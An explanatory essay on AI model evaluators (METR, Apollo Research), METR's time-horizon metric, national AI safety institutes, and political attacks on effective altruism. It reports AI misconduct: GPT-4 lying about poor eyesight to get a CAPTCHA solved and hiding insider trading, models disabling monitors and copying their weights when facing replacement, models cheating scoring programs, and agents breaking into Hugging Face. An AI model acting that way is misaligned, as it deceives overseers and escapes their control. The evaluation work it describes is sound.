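Some graduates of MATS and similar programmes now test other people's AI models for dangerous abilities, a job that barely existed before 2022. Nonprofits did this work first. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a public institute for it. Within two years, both governments had removed "safety" from their institute's name.

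### Why testing became a separate job

Developers of large language models do not know in advance what a model will be able to do. Training a model to predict text also teaches it skills nobody planned, and people discover these by testing it, which takes practice. A model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed once engineers give it tools, more time and a program that feeds results back to it. Evaluators call this elicitation, and if they do it badly, they can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

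AI companies can evaluate their own models, but they have an interest in the result. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in 2023 that AI companies could not "mark their own homework".

Company policies created more evaluation work. In September 2023 the group that became METR described "responsible scaling policies", under which a company promises stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of ability. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. Keeping such a promise requires someone to measure the models' abilities, and outsiders have little reason to trust the promise unless the evaluator is independent.

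### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's small theory group. In 2022, ARC hired Beth Barnes, like Christiano a former OpenAI researcher, to explore independent testing, according to an announcement quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Beth Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers, obtain money and avoid being shut down. It could not, but in one exercise it claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and became METR that December.

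In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described these first tests as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements with companies or commitments of access. Many readers had assumed the tests were more official.

Access has grown a great deal since then. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

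METR now examines companies as well as models. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a three-week exercise in which a METR employee attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before. Testing before release would come too late for this kind of danger, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI.

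Many of METR's staff came from the institutions it works alongside. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several researchers had worked at frontier AI companies, and that others came from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR's donors include EA-linked funds, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's institute.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had been through MATS, founded Apollo Research in London with several colleagues in 2023. Open Philanthropy provided early funding. Apollo specialised in testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them, while METR mostly tested what models can do. At the Bletchley summit that November, Apollo's researchers showed GPT-4 acting as a trader at an invented firm. The model received an illegal tip, often traded on it, and usually hid the reason from its manager.

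In December 2024 Apollo reported tests of six models. Each model received a goal and then came across documents suggesting that its developers meant to replace it or had a different goal. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by switching off a monitoring program or copying what appeared to be their own weights to another server. In some tests, Apollo instructed the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the results are better evidence of what these models could do than of what they would do in ordinary use.

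For this study, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's full release but could not read its hidden reasoning. In June 2026, by contrast, OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice when it released a later version. Apollo also worked with OpenAI that year on training models not to scheme. This may have been a good use of its expertise, but an evaluator that helps design a remedy is less independent when it judges whether the remedy works.

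### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known result is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model runs.

METR first pays people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

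The model then attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores. Finally they fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever *b* is. The table takes a model with a horizon of two hours and sets *b* to 1 for simplicity.

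| Time a person needs | Model's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same model therefore has an 80 per cent horizon of only half an hour. At either horizon, the model's chance of success can vary between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

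GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Much of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Estimates of much shorter horizons were also uncertain. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, gave an estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

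Cheating by models is a newer difficulty. METR (2026) began the same measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, passes three by exploiting the scoring program and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if METR excludes the tasks where the model cheated. The choice therefore determines whether the success rate is above or below the 50 per cent line.

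METR also warns against treating the time horizon as a measure of whole jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most work involves other people and unclear aims, and models do worse when people judge their work as a whole. The horizon probably also overstates what models can do, because task lengths are based on the times of contractors new to a program, who take longer to repair it than employees who know it well.

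The horizon is still useful for comparing models over time, because most of these limits apply to every model on the chart. It is much less useful for judging whether a particular model is safe. A model could still help someone make a weapon despite having a short horizon, and a long horizon for programming doesn't mean a model is inclined to misbehave.

### The Bletchley summit and the institutes

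Sunak held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, though the agreement was not legally binding. By April 2024, Politico reported, many companies had still not given the British government pre-release access to their most advanced models.

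Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up that April with £100m under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* names Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised President Biden on economic policy, as the American institute's first director.

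Other governments copied the idea, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024 they agreed to form a network.

| Institute | Created | Published resources or powers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £100m for the taskforce it replaced |
| United States | November 2023 | $10m allocated in March 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| European AI Office | May 2024 | Can demand documents and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover |
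| Singapore | May 2024, from an existing centre | S$10m a year |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | At least 30 staff planned |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9m over four years |

Most of these bodies are small, though METR raised commitments of about $71m in six months of 2026, seven times the American institute's allocation for 2024. Except for the European AI Office, which enforces a law, they depend largely on companies agreeing to cooperate.

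In July 2025 members of the network ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents that covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Such cooperation is modest but necessary, because two institutes that test the same model with different tools can easily reach different conclusions.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and governments and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the United Nations' reports on climate science, it summarises research and leaves policy to governments. The 2025 edition discusses bias, privacy, copyright and jobs alongside biological weapons and loss of control, so the most prominent international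 work under the name "AI safety" is broader than most of the research agendas that made the term familiar.

### What the British institute does

The British institute became the largest and most technical of the national bodies. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66m a year. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, led much of its research until 2026. Many other staff came from the companies whose models the institute tested, because few people elsewhere had the relevant experience.

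Some of the institute's tests assess whether a model could help an untrained person carry out laboratory work that might lead to a biological or chemical weapon. Others test whether a model can break into computer networks or do long tasks without help. A separate team attacks the safeguards that are supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and another studies effects on society, such as persuasion and emotional dependence. In 2024 the institute published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that others could use it.

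The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The best models could complete about half of the cybersecurity tasks the institute rated as apprentice level, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. The institute's expert attackers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, though for some newer models this took hours instead of minutes.

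The institute also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15m fund for work on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included the Canadian institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27m. Alignment researchers had long depended mostly on companies and a few private donors, so a state fund was a real change, though some of its money came from companies the institute tests.

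### How "safety" left the names

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work would not change.

Kyle's account was largely accurate. Most of the institute's published tests had dealt with misuse, cybersecurity and autonomy from the beginning, so in changing its name it dropped a promise to people worried about bias more than any large research programme. It did gain a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. But five months after the renaming it also launched the Alignment Project, whose research on controlling future AI systems is hard to describe as ordinary security work.

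In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI was to test commercial AI for threats to national security and protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulations.

CAISI staff continued to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, looking for weaknesses and for abilities relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. But their work, even if technically sound, also began to serve commercial rivalry more openly, which has little to do with preventing accidents. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and checked how often they repeated the Chinese government's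 claims.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In October 2026 the Trump administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. American officials had now dropped "safety", a broad and respectable word, and adopted "superintelligence", a term most AI researchers had considered rather embarrassing ten years earlier.

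### Paul Christiano's career

Christiano has worked for a company, a nonprofit and a government, and in 2026 he held posts connected with all three at once. Reports that seem to conflict mostly describe his posts on different dates.

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Leads alignment research at OpenAI |
| 2021 | Founds ARC |
| September 2023 | Joins the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce |
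| April 2024 | Becomes head of AI safety at the American institute |
| August 2026 | Returns to ARC as executive director, and keeps a part-time government post |
| September 2026 | Joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation |

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment because they thought his links to effective altruism could damage the institute's objectivity. The commerce secretary appointed him anyway, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He stayed on under President Trump, which suggests that officials in both administrations valued his technical knowledge more than they minded his associations.

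On 4 August 2026, Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that he was again running the nonprofit ARC and planned to spend the next six months there on research into explaining how neural networks work. He still worked for CAISI one day a week, according to a footnote.

Five weeks later OpenAI announced his new role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) refers to his government job in the past tense and reports that he joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit that controls it. According to the OpenAI Foundation's more precise account, he became a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board, and was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI. He promised to take no part in CAISI's work on OpenAI or in any of CAISI's model evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government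 can no longer use him for much of the work he had been doing there.

Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026). He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable, and he asked the public to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee he joined can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

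Some readers were dismayed. One resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that Christiano had influenced, and wrote that AI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety. Another asked about the agreement OpenAI's departing staff used to sign, which restricted criticism of the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed it in 2021 and had never said so publicly. He added that he held no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still held none.

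A more sympathetic commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to influence a powerful institution, as long as others stay outside. Whether the trade is reasonable depends on whether the committee would stop a release that the company wanted, and on whether enough respected people remain outside. Keeping enough of them outside is harder when governments and companies want to hire the same few experts.

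### Whether the institutes joined the camp

The British institute looks like part of the safety camp by two of the usual tests, since it works on the camp's problems, including alignment, and it hired many of the camp's people. It also funds part of the camp, as METR lists it as a donor. But most of its money comes from taxpayers, and ministers chose a name that distances it from the safety label.

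The American institute is further from the AI safety camp. Christiano and his colleagues brought over methods that evaluators had developed outside government, but the institute is also meant to defend American companies against foreign regulation, which nobody at MIRI or METR set out to do. The European AI Office has even less in common with any research community. Its officials enforce a statute and buy expertise when they need it. METR, for example, advises them under contract on assessing loss of control.

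Governments therefore took over the camp's methods more than they joined it. A minister may want to know whether a chatbot can help someone attack a power station without believing in an intelligence explosion. This is also why the testing survived governments that disliked the word "safety". The British alignment work fits this explanation less well, because its benefits to national security are more distant. It probably owes a good deal to the people the institute hired, several of whom have already left for Resolution.

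### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator can depend on a company for money, access, permission to publish or future jobs. METR is fairly independent financially. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and, according to its *Featured Research*, takes no payment for risk assessments. But it uses large amounts of free computing time on the companies' models, for both evaluations and its own research.

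METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and would accept donations from individual company employees, within limits. It now refuses donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction.

A more serious weakness is that METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. Financial auditors have a legal right to see a company's accounts, although, unlike METR, they are paid by the company they examine. A company unhappy with one report could offer less access for the next, and an evaluator that lost access to new models would have much less to publish. METR also does not test every important model. When it last updated its list of gaps, its time-horizon chart did not include Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

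Secrecy makes evaluators' work harder for outsiders to check. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of theft, but they also prevent most of METR's staff from noticing when a colleague has assessed a model too generously.

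Personal ties are common in such a small field. Ajeya Cotra, who used to advise Coefficient Giving on AI, is on METR's technical staff. She is married to Christiano, who has been on the board that controls OpenAI since September 2026. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

The clearest limit on evaluators' independence is the need for permission to publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice. Lawyers have a legitimate reason to check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff need to approve an independent assessment.

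METR has still published conclusions that companies would not have chosen, such as its finding about rogue deployments. This is good evidence that it does not simply do public relations for them, but it cannot show how a company would respond to a much worse finding about a model it was about to sell. A company could make its evaluators more credible by limiting its review to confidential facts and letting them say publicly whether it had asked them to remove anything else.

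## Critics who describe the field as one movement, 2023 to 2026

METR discloses its staff's marriages and former jobs as possible conflicts of interest. Some critics see ties like these as signs that evaluators, researchers and donors belong to one movement.

Critics from opposite ends of politics disagree about what the movement's members want. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the movement's ideas to eugenics. They think its members want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that talk of safety helps them do it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, traces the movement's funding to a few donors in effective altruism (EA) and thinks its members want to hold AI back.

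### The TESCREAL argument

"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, in roughly the order they appeared. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

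These critics start with the first eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children. The biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In a second wave of eugenics, people would use new technology, such as genetic engineering, to improve themselves and their children, without a government deciding who could breed. The critics place the transhumanists who organised in the late 1980s in this wave.

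The critics then connect those transhumanists to today's AI companies, and their history is mostly accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed his early plans on transhumanist mailing lists, and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. DeepMind's founders met an early investor at the Singularity Summit, and effective altruist donors later backed Anthropic.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and ableism, "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". They say the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of safety helps the builders evade accountability. They cite the writings of prominent people as part of their evidence for these attitudes. In 2002, for example, Bostrom's list of possible threats to humanity's future included "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent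 people might have more children. He expected other developments to make the problem irrelevant first.

Gebru and Torres's argument is weakest where it infers people's beliefs from the ancestry of their ideas. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation, and nobody infers a researcher's politics from her use of it. Gebru and Torres could answer that transhumanists inherited the eugenicists' aim of improving the species as well as some of their tools. That makes the connection closer, but it is still weak evidence of what an OpenAI engineer who has never read Huxley believes. Globaia, in its summary of the paper, concedes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds every view. Showing that the attitudes are widespread would require studying the people who now build AI, for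 example through surveys or hiring records.

The paper's practical advice does not depend on its account of where the ideas came from. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety protocols for those. Deciding what tests a system should pass is much harder if it is meant to do any task.

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, is the fullest reply. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. They share some beliefs, including that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans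 and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The concept of TESCREAL can help an outsider follow the argument between such people, but not predict which side anyone will take.

Brennan also thinks the dispute with Torres is mainly about facts. Anyone who believes AI could cause extinction within 30 years has reason to worry about it, whatever their ethical theory. Longtermism might even raise the priority of climate change, which the philosopher Toby Ord gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction.

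Brennan is less convincing about tiny probabilities. Torres objects to arguments in which a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the certain deaths of people alive now. Brennan answers that longtermists treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. But most of the Singularity Institute supporters Holden Karnofsky met had used such an argument to justify their donations. Researchers in 2026 mostly give much higher probabilities, so Torres's objection applies less to them than it did to the institute's donors in 2012.

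Critics can also use the label to assign people to the movement. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes Gebru's response, that Bengio had "decided to FULLY align himself" with the bundle. The citation shows that Bengio found Bostrom useful on this subject, but it is not evidence of Bengio's opinions on transhumanism or settling space.

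### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to the Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2025), he was alleging a $1bn plot by a shadow network of EA billionaires. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology and culture who has spent years mapping groups that favour strict AI rules or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

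Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors supply most of the field's money. That is not enough to support Sacks's conclusion, because people can distrust AI over their jobs or privacy without ever hearing from a group that Moskovitz funds. A fairer test would compare countries where such groups spend heavily with countries where they spend nothing.

Politico had reported on some of the same funding in 2023, and right-wing publications now took up the subject. The Washington Examiner ran two investigations of EA-linked fellowships in the same month as Sacks's remarks. In May 2026 the New York Post claimed that EA had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in newsrooms. Awesome Capital reposted the article as *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026). On 30 July Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics publication, republished an essay attacking EA for teaching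 that a stranger has the same moral claim on you as your daughter. The campaign against EA was therefore well under way before Jacob Coxon became publicly known.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a British mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post drew more than 170 million views.

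Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares in the company, though he still held equity in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried that competition would push companies to cut corners. The newspaper's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had moved from pretraining to safety research only a week before he left.

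Some of Coxon's colleagues confirmed his claim about them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent unless regulation or a coordinated slowdown intervened. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent on a similar condition. These estimates may be far too high, but they show that some researchers at the labs hold the belief Coxon described.

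Critics then looked into Coxon's past. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. He had read *Superintelligence* at school and socialized with London rationalists after university. He says he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

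Ben Goertzel, once the Singularity Institute's director of research and now a critic of it, thinks this background changes the story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he says that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. He takes the figure from the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, and calls it "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The scholarship programme did exist, and Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* puts its total at about $4.8m over two years. Even if Coxon received the money, a scholarship four years earlier would only make it more likely that he was already worried about AI, and he does not deny that he was.

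### The White House memo

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". In posts quoted by Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he predicted that people would soon learn whom the doomsayers were working for. The New York Post linked Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown to effective altruism. Right-wing researchers published maps of the movement's donors and organisations, and the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

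Axios seems to have been the first to report on the White House memo. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, a report for the Spanish agency EFE dated 27 September, credits Axios with the news that the memo had circulated that week. The memo attacked EA as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, and as contrary to the administration's economic and nationalist agenda. In November, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, added that the memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families".

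The references to shrimp come from arguments about animal suffering. DataRepublican, who made one of the maps under a pseudonym, says that Rethink Priorities, an EA-aligned think tank, gave 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one person, but concedes that the group did not present this as an absolute ratio of worth. The same essay argues that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction is not zero, since an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Torres makes a similar objection from the left. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, another attack from the right, says the movement comes close to eugenics because the philosopher Peter Singer connects the value of a life to mental capacity.

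### One chain, link by link

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, gives the most detailed version of the network argument. It alleges that effective altruists planned the slowdown campaign in advance and used an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to promote it. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack in July, so the allegation about it concerns only how people used it afterwards.

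The newspaper connects Moskovitz's money to METR and Redwood Research's 26 August report on the attack, and connects that report to Amodei. These connections are part of a longer chain, and the table lists a grade for each link.

| Alleged link | Independent support | Evidence of influence | Evidence of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant: Coefficient Giving funds Redwood | Yes: Stan puts the grant at $36m | Strong | Weak |
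| Former job: Ajeya Cotra, a co-author, worked at Coefficient Giving | Yes | Moderate | Weak |
| Forum accounts: Beth Barnes of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood use the EA Forum | Yes: the accounts are public | Very weak | None |
| Friendship: Paul Christiano, in whose nonprofit METR began, once lived with Amodei | Yes: Open Philanthropy disclosed it in 2017 | Moderate | Weak |

The grant matters most because Redwood could not easily replace it. Stan says Redwood "runs on" this money, so its staff have a reason to choose projects their funder values. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records an older grant that matters less, $1.25m from Open Philanthropy to Christiano's nonprofit in November 2022, when Barnes's team was still part of it. That grant could not have been meant to influence a report on an attack that happened nearly four years later. A grant would be evidence of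 coordination if the funder had commissioned this report or asked for changes to its findings.

From Cotra's former job we can infer whom she knows and probably some of her opinions, but not whether her old employer still directs her. A forum account is weaker evidence, since anyone can open one, including a critic. Her posts would be better evidence. People who share a house have time to persuade each other and can more easily make a private phone call years later, but someone would still have to show that the call took place. The newspaper also mentions whom one researcher used to date, which is irrelevant to the report.

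A chain of connections is weak evidence, because small fields are full of them. Suppose a field has 1,000 people and each knows 50 others at random. Any two people will then have 2.5 acquaintances in common on average, and about a 92 per cent chance of having at least one. Real friendships cluster, so the figures would differ, but an investigator who looks for a connection will usually find one. Peter Thiel co-founded *The Stanford Review* and gave early money to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, so the newspaper is itself linked to MIRI through one person.

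The evidence about Coxon's publicity is much stronger. *The Stanford Review* says the Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which came from an account less than a week old. He must have arranged the interview in advance. Pirate Wires later reported that the communications firm DEY. had helped with his media appearances, and said it had seen an email offering him for an interview on 9 September. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Fox News asked whether he worked with third parties on his campaign.

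If the email is genuine, that answer was misleading, unless Coxon thought the question was about his decision to resign. The email would show that people helped him plan his publicity, but not that they persuaded him to resign or had any part in the METR report or Amodei's essay. Pirate Wires also lists both Yudkowsky and Gebru as clients of the firm. By the newspaper's method of linking people, that would put Gebru, who made the TESCREAL argument, in the same network as MIRI.

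### How the accused answer

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health had received much more of the movement's money for many years. This matches the movement's history but may soon stop being true, because Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is growing quickly. Robinson's centre supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks the lack of a leader is good, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

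AFP calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a key figure in EA's early days and says he now distances himself from the movement. Karnofsky, his brother-in-law, now works at the company. Amodei may have sincerely given up the EA label while keeping the friends and opinions that came with it. He also has a commercial reason to keep his distance, because the administration has already fought with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

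In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer recalls that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He responds by citing effective altruism's record on poverty. GiveWell says donors have sent more than $2.6bn to the charities it recommends, and estimates that this will save over 340,000 lives. This is a good defence of the movement's giving, but it does not address whether Amodei is right about AI.

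In an editorial reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist says the administration finds it easier to attack effective altruists than their argument. It credits them with predicting AI's rapid progress, but thinks they probably sped it up by helping to start competing companies. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* is more hostile, arguing from the left that the philosophy gives rich donors a moral excuse for amassing power.

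Some people share the movement's worry about AI but did not start in the movement. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York in October, said he at first found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" but later decided he was wrong. Bengio and Stuart Russell came to the same concern through mainstream computer science, though both have since accepted money from the field's usual donors.

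Torres, who helped develop the TESCREAL argument, is harder to place on a map of the movement. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

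## How large and how unified the field is, 2022 to 2026

The critics' maps of the AI safety camp mostly show people who joined it before ChatGPT. Many others have taken up the subject since, and the most famous of them owed little to effective altruism or *LessWrong*. If most AI safety research now comes from people like these, it is misleading to call the field one movement. Researchers have tried to find out by counting staff, papers and collaborations, but their results depend heavily on whom they counted.

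### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 initial signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign.

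Hinton had announced at the start of that month that he was leaving Google so that he could talk freely about the danger. He had once expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years at the earliest, but by early 2023 he suspected that digital networks were already better at learning than brains are. Thousands of copies of one model can study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections, while people pass on knowledge slowly, mostly by talking. This argument, which came out of Hinton's own work on neural networks, is only a reason to expect very capable machines. Hinton has used a different argument, much like Steve Omohundro's, to explain why such machines might be harmful: gaining control is useful for almost any goal.

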